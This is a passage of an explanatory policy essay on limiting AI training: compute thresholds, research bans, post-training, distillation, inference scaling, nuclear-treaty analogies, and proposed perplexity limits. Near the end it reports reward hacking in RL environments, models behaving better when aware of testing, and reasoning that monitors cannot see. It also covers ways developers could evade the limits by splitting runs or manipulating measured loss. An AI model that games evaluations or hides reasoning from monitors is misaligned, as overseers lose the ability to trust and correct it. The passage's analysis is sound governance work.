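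That condition would be hard to apply. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Byte-pair encoding, another innovation on Barnett's list, was brought into language processing to translate rare words. An inspector could reasonably have approved both as research on a specific application, and both are now part of almost every general-purpose language model. To avoid such mistakes, a regulator would have to restrict a lot of harmless work.

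Governments would also need to know whether others were obeying the ban. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, in four groups.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Research needs few chips and leaves little to see |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review before publication | Inspectors must confirm that the checks cover all the work |
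| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring how people use models | Chips that inspectors do not know about escape |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting algorithms and models that can do AI research | Corporate security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Small clusters are the hardest problem. Scher considers a cluster of about eight H100s, more than most consumers own, effectively undetectable, and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. A cluster that size would also be legal under the MIRI draft, which lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so inspectors who found one would still have to discover what its owners were doing with it.

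The more promising measures therefore focus on people, or on the moment when someone tries to use a discovery. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects, and suggests modelling a whistleblower programme on that of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A researcher might find a better method on a hidden cluster but would need far more chips to exploit it fully, and using a monitored facility would expose the method. This check would fail if the researcher could use a large secret data centre.

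The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, although millions have basic skills. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. At the threefold yearly rate, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 4.2 years. If progress slowed in proportion to research, a cut to 10 percent would stretch that to 42 years. A ban could therefore be worthwhile even if inspectors missed many small projects.

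AI models that can do research weaken that argument, because anyone with the chips and a copy of a capable model could continue the work without hiring experts who might inform on the project. Scher proposes, among other things, stopping developers from building such models, perhaps by limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data. But models that can do useful AI research already exist. When Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that the models of the time could contribute much to the research it bans. The results from TasteVal and METR suggest that current models can. An agreement reached now would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

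The measures would also intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. The MIRI draft would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and authorities to monitor where they work. Scher's list adds monitoring software on work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

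There is a precedent in nuclear weapons research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they work outside government. Scher and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect a much larger field, in which researchers often publish their papers and code openly.

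Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the alternative is worse for privacy, because an ever-falling compute limit would eventually require governments to monitor home computers. This argument is strong if efficiency grows tenfold a year. If it grows only 1.5-fold, governments would have years to try lighter measures, such as limits on total research compute and rewards for whistleblowers, before having to choose between policing research and policing home computers.

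## Fine-tuning, distillation and inference after the counted run

Better methods and data make a new model more capable, but a developer can also build on an existing model by training it further, using it to train another or generate training data, or running it longer on each problem. A threshold that counts only pre-training compute excludes all of this, and broader rules still count some of it inaccurately.

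### Training a finished model further

To teach a model to reason, developers use reinforcement learning on math, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check. They need a pre-trained model, a supply of such problems, and compute, much of which goes into generating the model's attempts.

The early gains were large for the compute involved. In 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI had probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50 to 95 percent. They estimated that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and thought that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the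 compute figures. O1-high also reasons for longer before it answers, so training does not explain the whole gain.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its model R1-Zero. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Reinforcement learning has since grown. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described developers' spending on it as still small compared with pre-training. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that the major gains in capability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

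Few developers publish how they divide their compute, but the coding-software company Cursor has done so for one model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That leaves 15 percent for Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that Cursor started from, whose parameters anyone can download. On those figures, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute to change the model as the original developer used to create it.

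Cursor's previous model, Composer 2, started from the same version of Kimi K2.5, so none of the improvement came from a better starting model. Scores rose from 52.2 to 63.2 percent on Cursor's own coding test and from 61.7 to 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The new Terminal-Bench score is about level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor continued pre-training on a large collection of code before starting reinforcement learning, and the 85 percent includes both. A specialised coding model is also a poor guide to what the largest developers do. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, so it evidently expects a stronger starting point to help.

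Adding up pre-training and post-training compute, as the revoked US executive order did, would capture most of this compute but would not measure how much it improved the model. An extra 10 percent barely changes a model's total, but it may have made GPT-4o far better at science and mathematics.

### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows only which word came next, while the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, so the student learns more from each example. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used for the original. Meta later distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

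A full account of the compute behind a distilled model would include training the teacher, generating the teacher's predictions, and training the student. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI found that current policies typically count only the student's training. A company could therefore train and report one very large model, then distill it into many capable models that each appear to have used little compute.

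Under a ban, the teachers would be existing models. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. A teacher's parameters stay fixed while it produces predictions, so producing them would probably not count towards the limit. Inspectors could still refuse to approve distillation in runs above 10²² FLOP, because the draft's list of approved techniques also covers ways of generating data. Below that level, a developer could distil a model trained with a thousand times as much compute without telling anyone.

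Distillation mostly transfers existing abilities to cheaper models. On its own, it is unlikely to produce a model much more capable than the best available teacher, but it could give people with few chips much of what the largest models can do.

### Synthetic data

A model can also generate training text for another model, including worked solutions, exercises and simulated tasks with grading instructions. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the synthetic data with help from GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

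Good synthetic data can greatly improve small models at a narrow task. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after further training that used about 2 percent of its original training compute. Earlier models needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent. The small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of reasoning, so the gain is narrower than the score suggests.

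The rules disagree about whether to count the compute that produced the data. The AI Act's preamble counts it, while the American order did not. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it meets either of two tests:

- it directly updates the final model's parameters
- it creates training material that depends on the model's current state

They illustrate the second test with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, because the system searched through many possible continuations. Learning from the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

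The tests exclude data that other developers could reuse, even if a powerful model used a great deal of compute to generate it. This avoids counting the compute used to make a public dataset against everyone who uses it. It also gives developers a reason to move work out of the training run and into a dataset. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless a regulator asks for it. By the estimates above, the training that produced o1-high could fit within that allowance.

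### Longer reasoning and tools

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of thought, checking its steps and trying another approach. Developers can also connect a model to a web browser, a code editor or a database. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is software built around existing Claude models that made them much better at programming. Similarly, a guided tail made the B61 bomb more useful without changing its nuclear explosive.

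Thresholds on training compute do not cover any of this. The MIRI draft would monitor large clusters but let people keep running existing models on them. Its definition of restricted methods excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could undermine training thresholds. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

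*effective orders of magnitude* = *orders of magnitude of pre-training* + 0.7 × *orders of magnitude of extra inference*

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute only just reaches the MIRI draft's limit. Ord acknowledged that many methods stop helping after a certain amount of inference, but noted that OpenAI's models had kept improving on one reasoning test over a 10,000-fold range of compute.

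### The exchange rate between training and inference

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this argument against public results from four benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning over long documents. Barnett mentored the work as part of a MIRI fellowship, and MIRI has a stake in training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by estimated training compute and tokens generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

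In every release period, scores rose with more inference tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher and usually kept improving up to a larger number of tokens. Models with more training compute stayed ahead at every inference budget, so the best results needed both a lot of training compute and a lot of inference tokens.

A model needed about 25 (10^1.4) times as many tokens to match one trained with ten times as much compute. The example given for this figure shows a smaller factor of 14. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Both factors are within the range of 10 to 100 that the researchers Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023.

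Ord and Ruiloba Portilla agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. If a tenfold saving in training requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, then each order of magnitude of inference replaces 1/1.4, or about 0.7, orders of magnitude of training. They differ over how far the exchange can continue. Making up the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP of training would take 10^4.2, or about 16,000, times the inference, and the scores in the data level off well before that. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concludes that Ord's argument about deployed models is weaker than it looked, but that regulators should still allow for some gain from inference when they set a threshold.

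The exchange rate also depends on the task. The analysis compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same increase in tokens. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Inference seems to be a worse substitute for training when the problems are harder, and those are probably the problems that worry regulators most.

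Using 25 times as many tokens takes only about eight times as much compute, however, because the smaller model uses less compute for each token. Under the standard recipe, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the model only about 3.2 times larger, with the rest going into more data, so the larger model uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token.

Inference also takes little compute for anyone with only a few important problems to solve. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate 1.6 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train it. Compute becomes a serious obstacle only at scale. A company that needs 25 times the tokens for every task can run about one twenty-fifth as many copies of the model on the same chips. A training cap therefore does more to prevent the mass use of a powerful system than to prevent a single use by someone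 determined.

Training compute is an estimate for most closed models, and there were too few results to show whether the exchange rate is changing. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, in which a model makes many separate attempts and a program picks the best. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. Further training may therefore raise the level at which today's models' scores stop improving, even if pre-training compute stays the same.

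### Models that train their successors

Ord's second argument combines inference with distillation. A developer gives a model a great deal of inference compute so it produces better answers than usual. The developer then trains the model, or a new one, to produce those answers directly, and repeats the process with the improved version.

AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of how to play well and used a search to improve on the moves its network suggested. After every 25,000 games, training brought the network's own choices closer to those made with search. Within 72 hours, it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search, and with search it played far better than any human.

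Nobody knows how far language models could improve in the same way. Essays and business plans have no measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go. Ord thinks the process could stop early, need ever-larger models, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

Ruiloba Portilla's analysis does not refute this argument. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than the standard recipe recommends, which makes the models cheaper to run. Relative to that recipe, models have shrunk by about 42 percent a year. The cost of running one large set of tests at a given level of ability has fallen about 73-fold a year by the median estimate, or 27-fold by an estimate that excludes an outlier. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of generating training data, so the conditions for the loop exist, but public data cannot show whether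 developers are running it.

The MIRI draft's compute limit could apply to such a loop, because its definition of a training run includes repeated self-play. Inspectors would have to count the compute used for search as well as for updates, and treat all the rounds as one run. If they counted each round separately, a developer could keep every round below the threshold and still improve the model well beyond what one such round could achieve.

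Ord also worried that a company could run the loop in secret, because European oversight begins when a company releases a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this concern. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service. It is less clear that this covers a model used only to train its successor.

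### Counting the stages together

The most direct remedy is to count all training together, as the Commission does for the original developer. It treats all the developer's work on a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including work after release, as development of the same model. A developer who stays below 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training must keep counting and notify the Commission if later training takes the total past that threshold.

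A simple total gives every operation equal weight, but the o1-high and R1-Zero results indicate that some operations are more valuable than others. Regulators could give more weight to reinforcement learning, but nobody knows the right weights, and they would depend on the strength of the starting model and the quality of the problems. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. Since most leading developers now train their models to reason, that would come close to lowering the threshold for everyone. The Commission listed a review of its compute threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

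### Limits on changing someone else's model

A different rule applies when an outside company changes a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it cannot determine or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the bar is high enough that most people who fine-tune models do not take on these duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

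The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Scher and colleagues chose an absolute limit of 10²³ FLOP, meant to prevent large changes to existing models. For DeepSeek-V3, this cap would allow further training on about 450 billion tokens, or 3 percent of the original dataset.

The table applies both rules to real cases, as if an outside company had done the work in each.

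| Change to an existing model | Extra compute relative to original training | Provider duties under the EU guidelines? | Allowed by the MIRI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training for the 1.3-billion-parameter model | About 2% | No | Yes |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B | About 1%, or 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | About 20%, or 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP | No | No |
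| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Yes | No |

The European rule would not cover the change that turned DeepSeek's model into a strong reasoner. It also allows more compute for modifications when the original model took more compute to train. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the rule's one-third limit at almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore use more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold to modify that model without normally becoming its provider, while a company that used as much to train a new model would have to notify the Commission.

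The MIRI cap is strictest with the largest models, which suits its purpose better, but it would ban even routine fine-tuning of some of them. Its effectiveness also depends on post-training continuing to need a lot of compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 6.6 times the permitted amount. If the efficiency of reinforcement learning tripled each year, the rate in the standard early estimate for pre-training, the same result would fit under the cap in about 1.7 years. The rate for reinforcement learning is uncertain. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the method as very inefficient, while Epoch AI replies that it has probably improved substantially since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

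Inspectors would have to add up successive changes to the same model, as with split pre-training runs. They could refuse to approve a long series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but they would not see smaller ones. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, each of these smaller runs could use up to about 45 billion tokens.

### Models that anyone can download

Both rules are hard to enforce once a developer has released a model's parameters, because anyone with a copy can change the model and pass it on. Ord expected inference to reduce this danger, since a stolen or downloaded model that needs a lot of compute for each answer is less useful to people with few chips. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the protection may not last. But part of that fall comes from newer, better models, and restrictions on training and research would slow it.

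Hidden post-training would be slow on the chips that the MIRI draft lets people keep outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP if they ran at half their rated speed, as the draft assumes. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes 5 to 20 percent of the rated speed, so the run would take six months to two years. A group that only wanted to fine-tune a downloaded model could stay below 10²² FLOP, finish in about a week, and break no rule on compute.

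## How far the nuclear case is a guide to AI limits

People who compare AI limits with nuclear arms control usually want to borrow something specific from it. Scher and colleagues wanted precedents for writing numbers into a treaty. Besides the 150-kiloton test limit of 1974, their MIRI draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships each navy had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, looks to the history of the test ban for lessons about verification and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A government that expects AI to bring a lasting monopoly has no such reason to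 hold back.

Some critics of nuclear analogies object that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the great powers keep their weapons, and that nuclear weapons have little commercial value, whereas advanced AI could make its owners very rich. The test ban is a better precedent in one respect, because it did restrict the great powers. But the economic objection still applies, since no large industry lost its main product when governments stopped exploding warheads, and a cap on training would hit some of the world's biggest companies.

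### Banning an effect and banning an input

The zero-yield standard bans a supercritical chain reaction in the plutonium, whatever equipment causes it, so nothing a weapons laboratory invents can make such an experiment lawful. A compute threshold limits the amount of computing used, and developers need less of it every year to achieve the same result. The nuclear rule is clearly more durable in this respect. Article I has needed no amendment in 30 years, whereas the MIRI draft has to provide for changes to its numerical limits.

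The contrast is weaker in light of the test ban's purpose. The ban's supporters wanted to stop new weapons, and test explosions were an input to designing them, so the CTBT also limits an input. The weapons laboratories have also learned to work without test explosions, but slowly, and as far as the public record shows, the United States has not deployed an untested nuclear design in three decades. By comparison, if an AI developer's methods improved threefold a year under a compute cap, its effective compute would grow by a factor of 100 in a little over four years.

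One clear advantage of limiting an input is that inspectors can see it early. Seismometers detect a nuclear test after it has happened, but Daley points out that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Daley therefore defends training compute as a near-term warning indicator, but not as a permanent proxy for capability, since reasoning models can gain new abilities from longer inference without further training.

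### A line in physics and a line on a scale

Governments that distrust each other can still agree on what it means for a chain reaction to grow or die out. The nuclear powers also ended their haggling in 1995 by settling on zero. Training compute has no similarly obvious threshold between no training at all and no limit. Anyone who proposes 10²⁴ FLOP has to justify choosing it over 10²³ or 10²⁵, and will have to justify it again when methods improve.

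The zero-yield line is based on physics but, like a training-compute limit, it does not mark where the danger starts. The ban forbids a hydronuclear test with a yield equal to a few grams of TNT, however little the test adds to a well-tested arsenal, but it allows a country to fit a bomb with a guided tail that makes it more accurate.

The 1974 limit shows that governments can agree on an arbitrary number. But it is a poor precedent for stopping development, because 150 kilotons left ample room to test new weapons. Everyone could likewise respect a cap on training compute and still do most of the work it was meant to prevent.

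### What the permitted work produces

A subcritical experiment produces a set of measurements and leaves a sealed steel vessel. A government still needs designers, a plutonium factory and years of certification to turn those measurements into a weapon. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a model that already works, and its owner can copy it thousands of times the same day.

Permitted work has produced usable results in both fields, including, in the nuclear case, the lower-yield W76-2 warhead. A clearer difference is whether developers can test their changes. A developer who post-trains a model below the compute limit can run the finished model and measure its performance. Warhead designers cannot explode a modified warhead to see whether it works, so they stay close to designs that have already been tested that way. The test ban restrains them by leaving them unsure whether a new design would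 work, while an AI limit creates no such doubt about the models below it.

The two fields are most alike in having findings that only a full-scale trial can confirm. The smallest nuclear tests cannot show whether boosting works, and some improvements in AI training show their value only in large runs. But a warhead has to work at full yield, whereas uncertainty about how AI methods scale matters mainly to someone planning to break the limit. Even they could resolve it fairly soon, since a frontier training run takes months, while an informative nuclear test would take years to prepare.

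### Who is ahead when the limit begins

The test ban left the United States with far more test records than China. A training limit would similarly leave the leading AI companies with models that latecomers could not lawfully match by training from scratch. Governments outside the United States and China could complain, as Mexico did in Geneva, that the leaders were banning what they no longer needed.

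A limit on AI training would probably preserve a lead less reliably than the test ban has. American nuclear test records stay secret and slowly lose their value, but AI models spread, because anyone can download DeepSeek's parameters and developers can distil or steal the models that companies keep to themselves. Existing models can also help developers find better methods, so the models everyone already has would probably keep growing in value under a limit.

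Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance, and argues that it is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. The country that is behind might welcome warning of its rival's runs, but a leader that expected to win outright would have little reason to sign.

### How much remaining progress to accept

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a comprehensive test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much of that uncertainty to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and because underground tests were the ones that needed inspectors, the treaty signed later that year left them out.

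Daley expects the same kind of argument over compute. Governments would have to decide how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, how to add up a run split between several firms, and when better methods make the threshold obsolete. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to warn that opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Opponents of the test ban did this with decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on assumptions about geology and digging that each side chose to suit its case.

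In Daley's view, these problems make one another worse. Records of chip use can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, so governments will restrict what inspectors see. That leaves more doubt about cheating, which sceptics use to demand more access, and the fear of spying rises again. Better AI analysis makes both the monitoring and the spying more effective. Daley's main remedy is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept, though nobody has yet shown that this works against a determined state.

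The nuclear case is a good guide to the politics of verification but a poor one to its timetable. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. Governments' judgement in 1996 about what laboratories could achieve without explosions has also lasted fairly well. But a judgement about how much an AI developer can achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP might be out of date before enough countries had ratified the treaty containing it.

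### Measuring the result instead

Because a given amount of compute produces more capability each year, one alternative to limiting compute is to limit what the training achieves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier.

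Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *L* is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^*L*. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers take the measurement on the base model, which is the model as it stands after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

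Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that language models owe most of their intelligence to this kind of prediction, and that surprising new abilities have mainly come from improving it. Developers might therefore be able to use a single number to anticipate abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

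OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old pace, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half.

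A common limit would need a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

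### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's losses too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

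| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

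Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Over longer periods loss and score do move together, so loss is some guide to capability, but it can rank particular models in the wrong order.

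Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model look weaker than it is by raising its measured loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of their data drift away from that of the test. These changes don't have to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To score worse on a capability index, however, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

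This kind of manipulation is easy because a confident mistake raises a model's loss so much. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. For example, one model might give the right token a probability of 0.6 in eight cases out of ten and 0.3 in the other two, where it prefers a wrong token. Its average loss is 0.65. A second model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 in nine cases and 0.001 in the tenth. It is right more often, but its average loss is 0.74, so its perplexity is higher.

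Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards small base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan offers some evidence that larger base models behave better. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

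Four models from one company are weak evidence for that claim, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The prediction that companies would turn to reinforcement learning is more convincing than the claim about which route is safer, because they would have an obvious reason to.

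### Whether a loss limit reaches what a compute limit misses

Anthropic's disclosures also show how much a compute threshold now misses. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute to train than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law, and often far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single training run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

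A limit on how low a model's loss may go would deal with much of this. Loss falls when pre-training improves, whether through more compute, better data or a better method. The limit would therefore roughly cap effective compute, and the amount of compute a developer could lawfully use would shrink as methods improved. Regulators would not have to estimate the yearly gain in efficiency, for which published figures range from 1.5-fold to 20-fold.

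A loss limit would not cover post-training, longer inference or tools, whose importance has varied. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. The figures may not fully correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, but that is unlikely to explain why the loss changed so little.

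In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. The study covered 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model in a way that did not depend on how it splits text into tokens, then fitted a linear formula to predict the model's capability score from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. On those figures, a loss limit could at most slow progress to about half its original rate, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent of that rate. The result was similar for loss on code, web pages and other text, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had tested its models only on code.

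The true figure under a cap could be higher or lower. Companies that could not improve pre-training would put more people and chips into post-training, which would speed it up. But makers of downloadable models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and a cap would slow the supply of such models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, the limit would not stay effective for long.

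Small experiments would also continue. A company barred from training a better base model can still research how to train one. Anthropic's plan to delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks gives its researchers time for this, whether or not the company intends it. Larsen and colleagues worry that methods found this way would pile up unused. If a rival stole them, or governments relaxed the limit, capability could jump back close to its old trend. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point in reply to Davidmanheim and would rather cap the compute that companies use for research.

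Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit. They argue that a build-up of unused methods is a net harm only if the damage from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that nearly every way of slowing AI causes some kind of build-up. They would also limit the search for better pre-training methods, which brings back the problem of policing research.

### What inspectors would have to check

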